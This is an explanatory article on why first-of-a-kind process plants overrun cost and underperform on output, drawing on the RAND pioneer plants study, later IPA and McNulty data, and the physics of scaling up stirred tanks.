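# First-of-a-kind industrial plants: why they miss their targets, and whether better design could avoid it

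## What has to happen between a laboratory result and a working plant?

A first-of-a-kind plant is the first commercial-scale plant to use a given industrial process or design. Engineers use the term "Nth-of-a-kind" for later plants of the same design, which benefit from experience with the earlier ones. First-of-a-kind plants usually cost more and produce less than their designers forecast. Process development comes between a new idea for a process and its commercial use (Sie and Krishna, 1998). Much of it is scale-up, which means moving the same chemistry into larger and larger equipment.

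The subject also arises in debates about whether a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could replace the existing industrial supply chain with a simpler one of its own design. It would need many new processes. How quickly it could make the replacement would depend on whether those processes worked the first time or each needed years of building, failing and rebuilding.

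Many of the figures on first-of-a-kind plants go back to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that calls them "pioneer plants". *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) draws on confidential records from 34 companies on 44 chemical process plants in the United States and Canada. The sample includes a few ordinary plants as a baseline.

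### From the bench to the commercial plant

Suppose a chemist discovers a catalyst that turns vegetable oil into a paint solvent. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Each kilogram of oil that reacts gives 0.9 kg of solvent and 0.1 kg of water. A company hopes to make 4,500 kg of solvent an hour.

At the bench, the chemist runs the reaction in a glass tube at about ten grams an hour. Course notes from Universiti Malaysia Pahang list bench equipment at 0.001 to 0.1 kg an hour, pilot plants at 10 to 100, demonstration plants at 100 to 1,000 and commercial plants above that. The company is considering a 450,000-fold increase from the bench. Bench work establishes whether the reaction happens, how fast, at what temperature and with which by-products. It leaves a lot out, because the chemist uses purified oil and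 fresh catalyst, stops after an afternoon, and pours away any unreacted oil.

A commercial plant could not afford to discard the unreacted oil, so it would separate the oil and return it to the reactor. Impurities can build up in a recycle loop of this kind. Suppose the fresh oil contains 100 parts per million of an impurity that neither reacts nor leaves with the solvent. At 5,000 kg of fresh oil an hour, half a kilogram of impurity enters every hour, and within a year the loop would hold more than four tonnes unless the designers had provided a way to remove it. Merrow and colleagues found that impurity build-up and corrosion stood out among the design difficulties of first-of-a-kind plants.

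A mini-plant, which typically makes about 0.1 kg an hour, is a cheap way to catch such trouble. O'Reilly's *Development Stage*, a chapter of the handbook *Industrial Process Scale-up*, recommends it for processes that involve only gases and liquids. Operators can modify it quickly and, if its walls are glass, see any foaming inside. A company that plans to skip the pilot plant should make its mini-plant a scaled-down version of the whole commercial design, including every recycle flow.

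A pilot plant is a small plant built to produce data rather than profit. Ours makes 20 kg an hour. Its operators feed it the oil the company will actually buy, and deliberately vary the temperature and flow to find where the process stops working. A pilot therefore has to be easy to alter, and *Understand Pilot-Plant Design Specifications*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), advises against building one to commercial specifications. VTT (2024), a Finnish research organisation with a chemistry pilot open to outside companies, says a client should come away with evidence that the product stays consistent over extended runs and with design data for the larger plant. However, Meyer (2002), in *Scale-up of polymerization processes*, cautions that not every pilot is a valid small version of the industrial plant.

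A demonstration plant is closer to commercial size than a pilot, and engineers build it to prove that the linked process runs continuously. A pilot may already have linked the steps. The U.S. Department of Energy (2016), for example, expects a pilot biorefinery, which makes fuel or chemicals from plant matter, to run from feedstock to finished product on at least one dry ton a day. O'Reilly's *Demonstration Stage*, from the same handbook, puts a typical demonstration plant at 1 per cent of full capacity and 10 per cent of full capital cost, so the company loses at most a tenth of the investment if the plant fails.

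The size of each scale-up step varies in practice. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Learning from Case Studies* (2024) covers eight companies with recent first-of-a-kind projects, and notes that the market has no agreed definitions of the stages. Those companies scaled up by 10 to 100 times from pilot to early demonstration, and then by roughly 10 times to the next plant. Our demonstration plant would make 45 kg an hour under the handbook's rule and 450 kg an hour if it followed these companies' pattern. The smaller plant would risk less money but leave more of the scale-up for later.

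The first commercial plant comes next, at 4,500 kg an hour. The company builds it to make money, but it is also the first test of the process at that size. Its designers probably included oversized or duplicate equipment to be safe. The designers of later copies can replace guesses with readings from a running plant and leave out equipment that proved unnecessary.

Companies disagree about how many of these stages they need. Some in the RAND study were averse to large jumps in scale. Others were comfortable going straight from the bench to commercial scale and treated a pilot plant as a last resort, since even a small one can spoil a project's economics. Chemical Processing's *Pilot Plants Are Getting Smarter and Smaller* gives the usual engineering view that rushing or skipping a stage has historically raised the risk. Yet Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between the development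 facilities a company built and how its plant turned out. That finding is weak evidence because much of the data was missing. Also, if companies build pilots mainly for their hardest processes, the benefit of a pilot would be hard to see in such a comparison.

### Balances, capacity and ramp-up

A process step is a unit of a plant that carries out one physical or chemical change. The solvent plant has four steps, which clean the oil, react it, remove water, and separate solvent from leftover oil. The RAND plants averaged 5.4 steps.

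To size the equipment for each step, engineers write a heat and mass balance, the equations that account for all energy and material entering and leaving that step. Let *F* be the fresh oil fed per hour and *X* the fraction of oil that reacts on each pass through the reactor. In steady running, oil must react as fast as fresh oil enters, so the reactor has to take in *F*/*X* per hour, of which the recycle loop supplies *F*(1 − *X*)/*X*. If *F* is 5,000 kg an hour and *X* is one half, the reactor takes in 10,000 kg an hour and the loop carries 5,000 kg an hour.

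If the engineers were slightly wrong and only 40 per cent reacts on each pass, the loop would need to carry 7,500 kg an hour to maintain output. If its pumps can move only 5,000, the reactor can take in no more than 8,333, of which 3,333 reacts. The error of ten percentage points therefore cuts output by a third, to 3,000 kg of solvent an hour, even though every machine works as its maker promised.

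Heat works in the same way. If the reaction gives off 500 kilojoules per kilogram of oil, the chemist's glass tube releases about 1.4 watts, too little to notice. The full plant releases nearly 700 kilowatts, and the designers must include equipment to remove it.

Engineers can take the numbers in a balance from an earlier plant or calculate them from theory. In the average RAND plant, data from earlier plants supplied only 54 per cent of the balance equations. Merrow and colleagues point out that the position of a new step matters. If the last of ten steps is new, experience covers almost everything before it, but if the first is new, its uncertain output makes the design of the other nine uncertain too.

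Nameplate capacity is the output a plant was designed to produce, here 4,500 kg an hour or about 39,000 tonnes a year. Financial plans usually assume 85 to 95 per cent of nameplate, to allow for maintenance. No plant reaches that level immediately. During start-up, operators run the equipment on water or air, then at working temperature and pressure, and finally on the real materials. Output then climbs towards nameplate during a period called ramp-up. The RAND plants averaged about 40 per cent of nameplate in their first three months and 72 per cent in months seven to twelve. A plant that still runs badly after a year rarely improves much unless its owner spends substantial new capital on it.

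### Project definition and the cost estimate

Project definition comes between research and detailed design. At this stage the company fixes the plant's scope, layout, flows and main equipment, and begins to examine a site. The term also describes how completely these things are specified when somebody makes an estimate or commits money. Some companies in the RAND study worked through long checklists at this point, while others had practically no definition stage. An estimate for a plant with no site yet tends to come out low because it assumes a site without bad soil or difficult neighbours. Merrow and colleagues call this the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome".

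The estimate made at the end of project definition is especially important. A full engineering design can cost 10 per cent or more of the cost of the whole plant, so a company that pays for one has usually, in effect, decided to build.

Cost engineers classify estimates by how fully the project has been defined. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011) sets out the scheme of AACE International, a professional body for cost engineers. AACE issued a newer edition in 2020, but the classes that follow are from the 2011 version.

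| Class | Project definition complete | Typical purpose | Actual cost against estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Screening concepts | From 20–50% below to 30–100% above |
| 4 | 1–15% | Feasibility study | From 15–30% below to 20–50% above |
| 3 | 10–40% | Authorising the budget | From 10–20% below to 10–30% above |
| 2 | 30–75% | Cost control or bids | From 5–15% below to 5–20% above |
| 1 | 65–100% | Checking estimates or bids | From 3–10% below to 3–15% above |

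The ranges apply after the estimator has added a contingency, which is an allowance for costs that nobody can yet itemise. About one project in five should still fall outside the ranges, and new technology widens them. According to Christensen and Dysert, a Class 5 estimate for a repeat plant may be as accurate as a Class 3 estimate for a plant with a new process. RAND numbered its classes in the opposite direction, from 0 during research to 4 when the design is nearly finished.

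Cost growth is the rise from a plant's estimated cost to its actual cost. RAND measures it as estimated cost divided by actual cost, so a plant that was estimated at $80 million and cost $100 million has a ratio of 0.80. A lower ratio means a larger overrun.

### How long it takes

The stages in the RAND sample had these lengths, in months.

| Stage | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
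| Project definition | 14 | 0–54 |
| Engineering design | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

The averages add up to seven and a half years, but the stages overlap. Construction usually begins before the design is half complete, although the builders of a first-of-a-kind plant may wait until the design is nearly finished. The zeros are for standard units that needed no research and for projects that went straight to engineering. At the other extreme, one company spent more than fourteen years on research. Most of the variation comes from differences in size and complexity. The great majority of plants finished start-up within four months, but a few very slow cases raise the average.

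Recent projects are not obviously faster. Among the eight companies the U.S. Department of Energy studied, an early demonstration took at least two to two and a half years to develop and build, and a first deployment took up to five to seven years. These figures exclude the years of laboratory work. They also come only from projects that had secured funding, so they probably understate how long projects usually take.

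### Five reasons a plant can disappoint

When a plant falls short, engineers can usually say what broke. Merrow and colleagues list four causes of trouble at start-up: equipment that fails, equipment that is inadequate for its task, operator error, and improper design, which is generally by far the most serious. But a pump might be undersized because somebody ignored a known figure, or because nobody had the figure. Whether better design could have avoided the fault depends on what the designers could have known, and there are five possibilities.

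1. The information existed, but nobody used it. The oil supplier's data sheet gave the chloride content, and the people who chose the steel never read it.
2. Someone could have calculated it from known laws. The recycle flow in the solvent plant follows from simple arithmetic once the conversion is known.
3. Only a measurement could have supplied it. No theory predicts how quickly residue from this particular oil will clog this particular catalyst, but a pilot run on the real oil would show it.
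4. It needed years to appear. The catalyst weakens slowly, or the steel cracks in its fourth winter, long after any affordable trial would have ended.
5. The fault lay in management, labour, finance or regulation. The process works, but the contractor is badly supervised, the lender withdraws or the permit rules change.

The RAND data give only limited support to engineers' tendency to blame outside events. Inflation, new regulations, changes of scope, strikes, bad weather and similar events explained about a quarter of the average underestimate of cost. The other three quarters arose inside the projects. That share includes the effects of poor management, which Merrow and colleagues found no way to measure in dollars.

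The distinction between ignored information and missing information is the hardest to draw, because a fact's importance is clearer in hindsight. After a failure, people say the problem was already known. The RAND study gives examples such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete," or that so-and-so had found the contaminant in that feedstock in 1963. Sometimes they are right, and a telephone call could have prevented the fault. But a large project rests on thousands of facts, and before the failure nothing showed that this one would matter. A fair test is whether a competent designer had a reason to look for it at the time.

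The line between what engineers calculate and what they measure also moves, though for a better reason. A balance calculated from theory is only as good as the theory, and engineers with better theory and faster computers may be able to calculate what an earlier generation had to measure.

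## How often do first plants miss their cost and output targets?

In the RAND study, 22 of the 43 plants with usable production records ran at less than 85 per cent of their nameplate capacity in months seven to twelve. Financial plans assume at least 85 per cent. Final costs almost always exceeded the estimates. Merrow and colleagues fitted two equations to the records, one for cost and one for output, to find what the worst plants had in common.

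### How RAND collected its figures

No suitable data covered more than one company, so RAND asked companies to volunteer their records. Each company chose its own plants, but RAND asked for medium-sized or large ones, built within the previous fifteen years, that involved some technical change. It also asked companies not to choose a plant solely because its cost or output had differed greatly from plan. Of the 34 participants, thirteen were chemical companies, ten were oil companies and five were in minerals or metals. They supplied some 400 facts about each plant, which took about six months and $10,000 per plant. The average plant had cost $175 million in 1980 dollars.

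A plant's final cost reflects bad luck as well as bad estimating, so Merrow and colleagues removed the effects of what no estimator could have foreseen. They converted all costs to 1980 dollars and replaced the estimators' guesses about inflation with the actual rates. They adjusted nine estimates for plants whose owners later changed the capacity or the products. They also subtracted the cost of strikes, bad weather and any regulation introduced after the estimate. However, they kept the cost of every design change that the process turned out to need, such as an extra unit to remove impurities. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the plant itself and its site.

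The table shows how the estimates compared with actual costs after these corrections. The last column is the accuracy that engineers conventionally expected.

| RAND class and stage | Number of estimates | Average estimate as share of actual cost | Standard deviation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: research | 7 | 49% | 23 points | ±40% |
| 1: before the end of project definition | 18 | 62% | 23 points | ±30% |
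| 2: end of project definition | 30 | 78% | 15 points | ±20% |
| 3: engineering under way | 27 | 83% | 12 points | ±10% |
| 4: design nearly finished | 24 | 93% | 8 points | ±5% |

First estimates averaged 49 per cent of the actual cost, although only seven estimates went into that average. At that average, a plant cost about twice its first estimate. The 78 per cent average is more important because it covers the estimates companies in effect used when deciding to build. At that average, a plant cost 28 per cent more than estimated.

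The errors in early estimates varied too much for a company to correct them by doubling every estimate. Plants within one standard deviation of the class 0 average cost between 1.4 and 3.7 times their estimates.

The table probably understates how far off companies' working estimates could be, because Merrow and colleagues left out estimates that had been reduced under pressure from managers. In several cases managers rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back. The estimators usually lowered it by cutting the contingency and making more optimistic assumptions, and the reduced estimate was routinely further from the final cost than the original.

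### What predicted a cost overrun

The first equation predicts the ratio of estimated to actual cost. Merrow and colleagues obtained it by regression, which finds the weights that make a sum of several factors best fit the recorded results. The calculation starts from 1.122 and adjusts for each factor as follows.

| Factor | Scale | Change in the ratio per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimated cost in technology new to commercial use | 0 to 100% | −0.00297 |
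| Trouble with impurities during development, as rated by engineers | 0 to 5 | −0.02125 |
| Number of process steps | 1 upwards | −0.01137 |
| Share of three minor items that the estimate included | 0 to 100% | +0.00111 |
| Lack of project definition, if the process is proven at or near commercial scale | 2 to 8 | −0.04011 |
| Lack of project definition, if the process is still in research and development | 2 to 8 | −0.06361 |

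Only one of the last two rows applies to any given estimate. The definition score measures how much engineering has been done and how much is known about the site, including its layout, soil, environmental rules and safety requirements. A score of 2 means this work is complete, and 8 means the company has chosen no site and done no engineering. The three minor items are land, initial stocks and the wages of staff hired before opening. They are too small to cause large overruns, but Merrow and colleagues suspect that whether an estimate includes them indicates how detailed it was overall.

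The invented solvent plant from the previous section has a first estimate of $50 million. New technology accounts for 40 per cent of that, the engineers rate impurities at 3, the plant has four steps, and the estimate includes one of the three minor items. If the process is still in development and the definition score is 6, the ratio of estimated to actual cost comes to 0.55, so the plant should cost about $91 million.

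If the company completes the development work, surveys the site and continues the engineering until the score falls to 3, the ratio rises to 0.81, and a $50 million estimate would imply a final cost of about $62 million. In practice the later estimate would exceed $50 million, because the engineers would have found things to add to it, so the $29 million drop in the implied cost does not measure what the extra work saves. The main gain is that the company learns the likely cost before it commits the money.

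The equation accounts for 83 per cent of the variation between the 106 estimates, and its predictions fall within 15 percentage points of the true ratio for 94 per cent of them. New technology and poor definition both matter, and they worsen each other's effects, since each point of missing definition has about one and a half times as much effect while the process is still in development.

### What predicted low output

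The average output of 72 per cent in months seven to twelve hides a wide spread. More than half the plants produced over 75 per cent, while 23 per cent of them produced half or less. Owners later lowered the official capacity of many of the worst plants for good, and most of those owners reported losing money. (The RAND text also gives about 63 per cent for months seven to nine, with only marginal improvement afterwards, which does not fit an average of 72. The study's breakdowns by type of plant do average to 72, so that figure is probably the right one.)

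Low output is expensive because most of a process plant's cost is the cost of building it. Merrow and colleagues calculated what a hypothetical $1.6 billion plant that makes oil from shale would have to charge to earn a 15 per cent return. The price would be under $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85 per cent of capacity throughout its life, but over $60 if it ran at 50 per cent. If it ran at 30 per cent for its first three years and at 90 per cent from then on, the price would still have to exceed $50.

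The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 per cent of nameplate capacity, and the other 34 averaged 66 per cent. The material a plant handled mattered just as much. Plants that mainly handled liquids and gases averaged 84 per cent, while the 15 that mainly handled solids averaged 49 per cent, and only two of these reached 85 per cent.

The output equation combines these differences with two others:

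output (% of nameplate) = 85.77 − 9.69 × new steps + 0.33 × balances − 4.12 × waste − 17.91 if the plant handles solids

"Balances" is the percentage of the heat and mass balance equations that came from earlier plants. "Waste" is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of the trouble they had with waste handling during development. Here is the calculation for two imaginary plants.

| | Solids plant | Liquids plant |
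|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.77 | 85.77 |
| New steps: 4 and 1 | −38.76 | −9.69 |
| Balances from earlier plants: 20% and 80% | +6.60 | +26.40 |
| Waste difficulty: 3 and 1 | −12.36 | −4.12 |
| Solids | −17.91 | 0 |
| **Predicted output** | **about 23%** | **about 98%** |

The equation accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in output, with a typical error of about nine percentage points.

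The number of new steps predicts output better than the proportion of steps that are new, probably because the steps in a continuous plant form a chain, so one failure can stop everything. If each new step had an 80 per cent chance of working properly (an invented figure), the chance of four all working would be only 41 per cent, however many proven steps surrounded them. The price of a new step made little difference, since a cheap unit can stop a plant as easily as an expensive one.

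Merrow and colleagues were most surprised by how much a plant's output depended on knowledge of its heat and mass balances. The number of new steps alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in output, and adding knowledge of the balances raised this to 80 per cent. Solids plants had little of this knowledge. On average, only 26 per cent of their balances were based on data from earlier plants, against 69 per cent for liquid and gas plants. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that engineers' theories of how solids behave were much more primitive than those for liquids and gases.

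Of the five reasons given earlier, low output was associated with a lack of information that nobody yet had. Better calculation might have supplied some of it, and a pilot plant could supply some too, but Merrow and colleagues counted a step as new until somebody had used it commercially, even if a company had piloted it. They advised builders of demonstration plants to use equipment the same size as the commercial plant would need.

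A planner can apply the output equation as soon as a basic diagram of the process exists, but the equation predicts only the size of the shortfall. A planner who gets an answer of 23 per cent knows that the plant will probably run badly, but not whether the cause will be a blocked pipe, a corroded valve or an undersized pump.

Companies could have avoided some of the risk. Merrow and colleagues found that they often introduced several new steps at once when they could have introduced each one separately. The plants that ran below 40 per cent of nameplate capacity had four or more new steps and very few balances from earlier plants. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), a later RAND study of 52 very large civilian projects, advised sponsors to ask whether a project needs new technology at all.

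### New links between proven steps

A plant can also be new because it connects proven steps in a way that nobody has tried. Merrow and colleagues counted these new connections because they expected them to cause problems that would appear only at start-up. The count alone was weakly associated with lower output, but it added nothing to the prediction once the equation included the other factors.

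They were surprised and offered no explanation. Most likely, the balances already accounted for the effect of new links. When a proven reactor feeds a proven separator for the first time, the separator receives a mixture it has not handled before, so engineers cannot copy its balance from an earlier plant. A plant with many new links would therefore already score badly on balances.

Later figures suggest that this is only part of the answer. They come from Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that Edward Merrow, the lead author of the RAND study, later founded. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) reports that each new link is associated with a loss of 4.7 per cent of nameplate capacity in months seven to twelve, 2.7 per cent more cost growth and an extra half-month of start-up.

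This does not flatly contradict the RAND result, because the IPA figures adjust for the number of new steps but apparently not for the balances. Yet each new link reduced the share of balances taken from earlier plants by only 2.5 percentage points, which would lower output by just 0.8 points in the RAND equation. Merrow suspects the true reduction is considerably larger, because project teams often discovered later that their balances were unreliable. The RAND sample may also have had too few new links to reveal their effect. Either way, RAND's 1981 result is poor evidence that new links do not reduce output.

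### How far to trust the equations

The RAND study's equations are probably less accurate than they look. Merrow and colleagues had some 400 facts about each plant but only 43 plants, and they chose the four factors that fitted output best. With so many candidates, some will fit partly by chance. They then tested the equations on the same plants they had used to fit them. The cost equation also uses 106 estimates from only 40 plants, and estimates for the same plant are likely to be wrong for the same reasons.

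Hindsight may have affected the ratings. Engineers rated the difficulty of waste handling and impurities when RAND collected its data, on average more than six years after the plants were completed. Someone who had watched a plant fail might well have remembered its development as harder than it was. Merrow and colleagues say that when they tried the scales on projects still in development, engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point. This suggests the scales give consistent ratings, but it does not rule out hindsight in the original ones.

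The output equation also gives impossible or unlikely answers at the extremes. It predicts that a solids plant with six new steps, no balances from earlier plants and the worst waste rating would produce −11 per cent of nameplate capacity, which is impossible. For a liquids plant with no new steps, complete balances and no waste trouble, it predicts 119 per cent, which is conceivable but unlikely. The equation is most useful for plants close to the sample average.

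That sample of volunteers was not random either, and some companies declined to take part because the data were too sensitive. By design, it overrepresented innovative plants and plants that handle solids. Confidentiality agreements stopped RAND from publishing data on individual plants, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The plants are also old, and engineers now have far better instruments and process simulators.

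RAND nevertheless intended people to use the equations, and published instructions in the *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983). The original study more cautiously advised companies to fit similar equations to their own past projects. It also warned that some estimators had already begun to add allowances based on the study, so anyone who then applied the equations would correct for the same error twice.

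No independent group appears to have published a test of either equation on later plants. In principle, a simple test would be to score a set of new plants before start-up, record the predictions and compare them with output a year later. Until that happens, the exact weights deserve much less confidence than the broad differences, such as 94 per cent against 66, which are plain averages and do not depend on the choice of equation.

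### Later evidence on output and cost

In 1998 the metallurgist Terry McNulty surveyed a separate set of 41 plants, mostly in mineral processing, and drew four curves of output against time, from very successful (Series 1) to unsuccessful (Series 4). Series 1 plants mostly used mature technology, had equipment similar in size and duty to that in earlier successful plants, and followed thorough pilot tests of any risky step. Series 4 plants had incomplete pilot tests, prototype equipment and poor commissioning (preparing a finished plant to run).

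McNulty's collection has since grown to about 140 cases. About half followed the Series 1 curve, and the rest did not reach design capacity within a reasonable time. That share is close to the RAND result, though the two studies define success differently and McNulty's plants include many that were not the first of their kind. In 2014 McNulty drew an even faster curve from the best 23 of the 81 cases he then had. Some Series 1 plants had used new technology, so a plant with new technology can still succeed if the preparation is good.

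One weakness of the curves is that McNulty sorted the plants by how they turned out before listing what each group had in common. An investigator who knows that a plant failed can easily call its pilot tests incomplete. Companies and lenders still use the curves to judge the risk of new projects. In *Industry Track Record in Ramping-up Critical Mineral Projects*, Verbaan applies them to newer commodities such as lithium and rare earths, and notes that these projects have few existing plants as benchmarks.

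Evidence on cost comes from a much larger set of energy projects, most of which were not first-of-a-kind plants. In 2025 Benjamin Sovacool, Hanee Ryu and colleagues published data on 662 projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. The average project cost 40 per cent more than planned and finished almost two years late, as Hurley reports for Boston University, where the research took place. More than 60 per cent went over budget. CFO Brew's *Energy infrastructure is taking too long and is too expensive* (2025) gives a combined budget of $812 billion and a combined cost of $1.358 trillion, a rise of 67 per cent. This is higher than the average project's 40 per cent, which implies that projects with larger budgets tended to have larger percentage overruns.

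The average cost overrun depends heavily on which projects are in the sample. An earlier set of 401 electricity projects, from Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, had an average overrun of 66 per cent. Power Magazine lists average overruns of 102.5 per cent for nuclear plants, 36.7 per cent for hydropower and 9.7 per cent for fossil-fuel plants, while solar projects came in 2.2 per cent under budget. Hydropower is an old technology, so its overruns can hardly be due to unfamiliar physics. But a dam depends on the ground beneath it, which differs at every site, whereas a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels.

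### What IPA found in its own records

IPA's files contain just under 1,300 major projects with some degree of innovation, about thirty times as many as the RAND sample. About half of the IPA projects were new only in how they linked proven steps. IPA sells project advice and reports data from its own work, so its results are a useful follow-up to the RAND study but not an independent check.

Merrow reports that each new step is associated with 3.1 per cent more cost growth, yet companies add only about 0.3 per cent to their contingency for it. In oil refining, where innovation is rare, each new step is associated with an 11 per cent increase. Even a technology that is new only to the company using it is associated with an average increase of 8 per cent. Merrow thinks project teams understand the risk perfectly well, and blames office politics for the low contingencies.

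The RAND study had already found no improvement in estimating over the roughly twelve years it covered. Merrow and colleagues gave several reasons. Most of a company's plants are standard, and the usual methods work tolerably well for them. Many companies did not keep or analyse the records that would have shown the pattern. After a failure, they tended to identify the immediate cause, such as a particular pump or valve, and conclude that the same fault would not happen again. They were often right, but something similar would go wrong at the next plant.

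Judging by IPA's output data, the RAND equation may overstate the loss from new steps in liquid and gas plants. The equation subtracts 9.69 points for every new step, whatever the material, and a fixed 17.91 for solids. In IPA's data, the loss associated with each new step depends on the material. It is 2.6 per cent in a liquid or gas plant, but nearly 8 per cent in a plant that takes in a uniform solid. With three new steps, plants that take in a uniform solid average 65 per cent of planned output in months seven to twelve, and those that take in a variable mixture, such as raw ore or household waste, average less than half.

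In one of IPA's cases, a company planning to recycle a certain plastic skipped the pilot plant because its chemistry worked well at the bench, but the chemists had used simulated waste. Halfway through building the commercial plant, the company found that real waste contained cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum, and that the process could not handle one of the contaminants. It had to stop and build a pilot plant. Running the bench reactor on real waste would have revealed the problem earlier.

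Pilot plants do not always supply the missing data. Among IPA's chemical projects, pilots that included the whole process failed to produce the essential information 30 per cent of the time. Smaller units that tested only a few steps cost about half as much but failed 60 per cent of the time. One project went successfully from the bench to a plant 350,000 times larger without a pilot, a jump almost as large as the one in the solvent example. But only two of its steps were new, and it handled only liquids and gases.

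### Overruns without new technology

Plants that use proven technology also overrun, which suggests that new technology is not the main cause. Barshop's *Low-Carbon Projects* describes twelve projects that IPA evaluated in fields such as biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture. Their owners approved them between 2017 and 2022, at an average cost of about $100 million. All twelve used commercially proven technology, yet their costs grew by an average of 31 per cent and they took almost 50 per cent longer than planned.

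IPA had already removed the effects of the pandemic and of higher prices. It also compared the twelve with 436 other projects of similar technical complexity from the same years. On average, those projects had no cost growth and took 25 per cent longer than planned.

Barshop blames the owners' haste to win government subsidies, some of which had completion deadlines while others went to whoever applied first. The owners planned to build 14 per cent faster than the industry average and approved the projects before they were well defined. As the design progressed, the engineers typically found that they had underestimated the work, and the extra engineering and purchasing delayed construction. A project that would normally take 30 months had a target of 26 and took about 38.

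The RAND cost equation fits this account fairly well. For a five-step plant with no new technology, no impurity trouble and an estimate that includes one of the three minor items, it predicts a cost about 2 per cent under the estimate if definition is complete. With the worst definition score, it predicts an overrun of 28 per cent, close to the 31 per cent in IPA's group. However, that score would mean approving a plant with no site and no engineering, and it is unlikely that all twelve owners did that.

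Technical problems may have caused some of the growth. Half the projects used technology new to the company, which on Merrow's figures would add about four percentage points to the group's average. Merrow also says that new links between proven steps are nearly universal in early renewable energy projects. Two such links per project would add about five more points. Barshop says the project histories show that technical problems were not the cause, but the histories are not public.

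Twelve projects is also a small sample, and IPA has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it advises companies on how to define their projects. But the result agrees with what RAND found four decades earlier in a different set of plants. If Barshop is right, the owners of these twelve projects needed a few more months to survey the sites and finish the drawings before they committed the money, and a better process would have helped little.

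## Why does a process behave differently in a larger vessel?

If engineers make a tank ten times larger in every dimension, its walls have 100 times the area and it holds 1,000 times the liquid. The molecules and catalyst grains inside stay the same size. Physical effects therefore grow at different rates, and an effect too weak to notice in the laboratory can dominate in the full-size vessel.

### Dimensionless numbers and model tests

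An equation that holds in metres must also hold in feet. Engineers can therefore rewrite it using only ratios that have no units, called dimensionless numbers. By the Buckingham pi theorem, the number of ratios they need is the number of variables minus the number of independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time.

For example, the power *P* that a stirrer draws depends on its rotation speed *n*, its diameter *D*, and the liquid's density *ρ* and viscosity *μ*. These five variables involve three basic units, so two dimensionless numbers are enough:

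power number = *P* / (*ρn*³*D*⁵)

Reynolds number = *ρnD*² / *μ*

For a given shape of tank and stirrer, the power number depends only on the Reynolds number, so an engineer can measure the relationship between them in a small tank and use it for a large one.

The Reynolds number is the ratio of a fluid's inertial forces to its viscous forces. For most stirrers, the flow is turbulent when this number is above about 10,000. The Damköhler number is the ratio of the time the flow takes to mix or carry the ingredients to the time they take to react. The ingredients mix before much has reacted if this number is far below one, but react wherever they first meet if it is far above one.

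Two flows with the same shape and the same dimensionless numbers are scaled copies of each other, so engineers can test a small model of a wing instead of the real one. If they test a tenth-scale model at the real aircraft's speed and temperature, in air compressed to ten times its normal density, the model has the same Reynolds number as the real wing and the same ratio of air speed to the speed of sound.

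A model ship tested in water cannot reproduce both the waves and the friction of the real ship. To make the right waves, a model at one twenty-fifth scale has to move at one fifth of the real ship's speed. Its Reynolds number is then 125 times too low, so friction on the hull is too large a share of the drag. Naval architects calculate the friction separately and correct for it.

Reactor designers have less freedom than wing testers, who can compress the air. A pilot plant has to run on the real chemicals, because a substitute would react differently. That fixes the density, viscosity and reaction speed, so the main thing left to adjust in a stirred tank of a given shape is the stirrer's speed. If the tank becomes ten times wider, the stirrer has to turn 100 times more slowly to keep the Reynolds number constant, but at the same speed as before to keep the Damköhler number constant, so the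 designer can't do both. The designer also has to remove the heat.

### Enlarging a stirred tank

Suppose a company has a tank that is 30 cm wide and holds 21 litres of a watery liquid, with a 10 cm stirrer that turns five times a second. It wants a tank of the same shape that is ten times larger in each direction and holds 21,000 litres. A formula in Cleaver's *Rules of Thumb* for a typical tank of these proportions puts 99 per cent mixing at about 39 turns of the stirrer, which takes about 8 seconds in the small tank.

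Designers most often keep the power per unit of volume constant. In turbulent flow the power number is constant, so power is proportional to *n*³*D*⁵. Volume is proportional to *D*³, so power per unit of volume is proportional to *n*³*D*². When *D* rises tenfold, *n* has to fall to 10^(−2/3), or 0.22, of its value in the small vessel. The large stirrer then turns about once a second and takes 36 seconds to mix the tank.

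The company would need 100 times the power per volume to keep the mixing time at 8 seconds, as the University of Manchester's *Stirred-Tank Reactors* also shows. With a common type of stirrer, the power would rise from about 6 kilowatts to about 600 kilowatts. The table compares the large tank with the small one under four possible rules.

| Kept constant | Stirrer speed | Mixing time | Speed of stirrer tips | Reynolds number | Power per volume |
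|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per volume | × 0.22 | × 4.6 | × 2.2 | × 22 | × 1 |
| Tip speed | × 0.1 | × 10 | × 1 | × 10 | × 0.1 |
| Mixing time | × 1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 100 |
| Reynolds number | × 0.01 | × 100 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 0.0001 |

Tip speed matters when the stirrer could damage something fragile, such as crystals or living cells. *Mixer Scale-Up Demands Constant Attention* (Chemical Processing, 2013) warns that holding a dimensionless number constant often gives wrong or impractical results for mixers. In the last row, for example, the tank would take 13 minutes to mix if the Reynolds number were held constant.

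Slower mixing affects fast reactions most. According to Cleaver, mixing causes no trouble if the reaction's half-life (the time in which half the material reacts) is at least eight times the mixing time. That threshold is 62 seconds in the small tank and 290 seconds in the large one, if both are stirred with the same power per unit volume. A reaction with a half-life of 100 seconds would work well in the small tank, but in the large one some of the reaction would happen before the ingredients had mixed. The region near the inlet would have too much of one ingredient, which can produce unwanted by-products.

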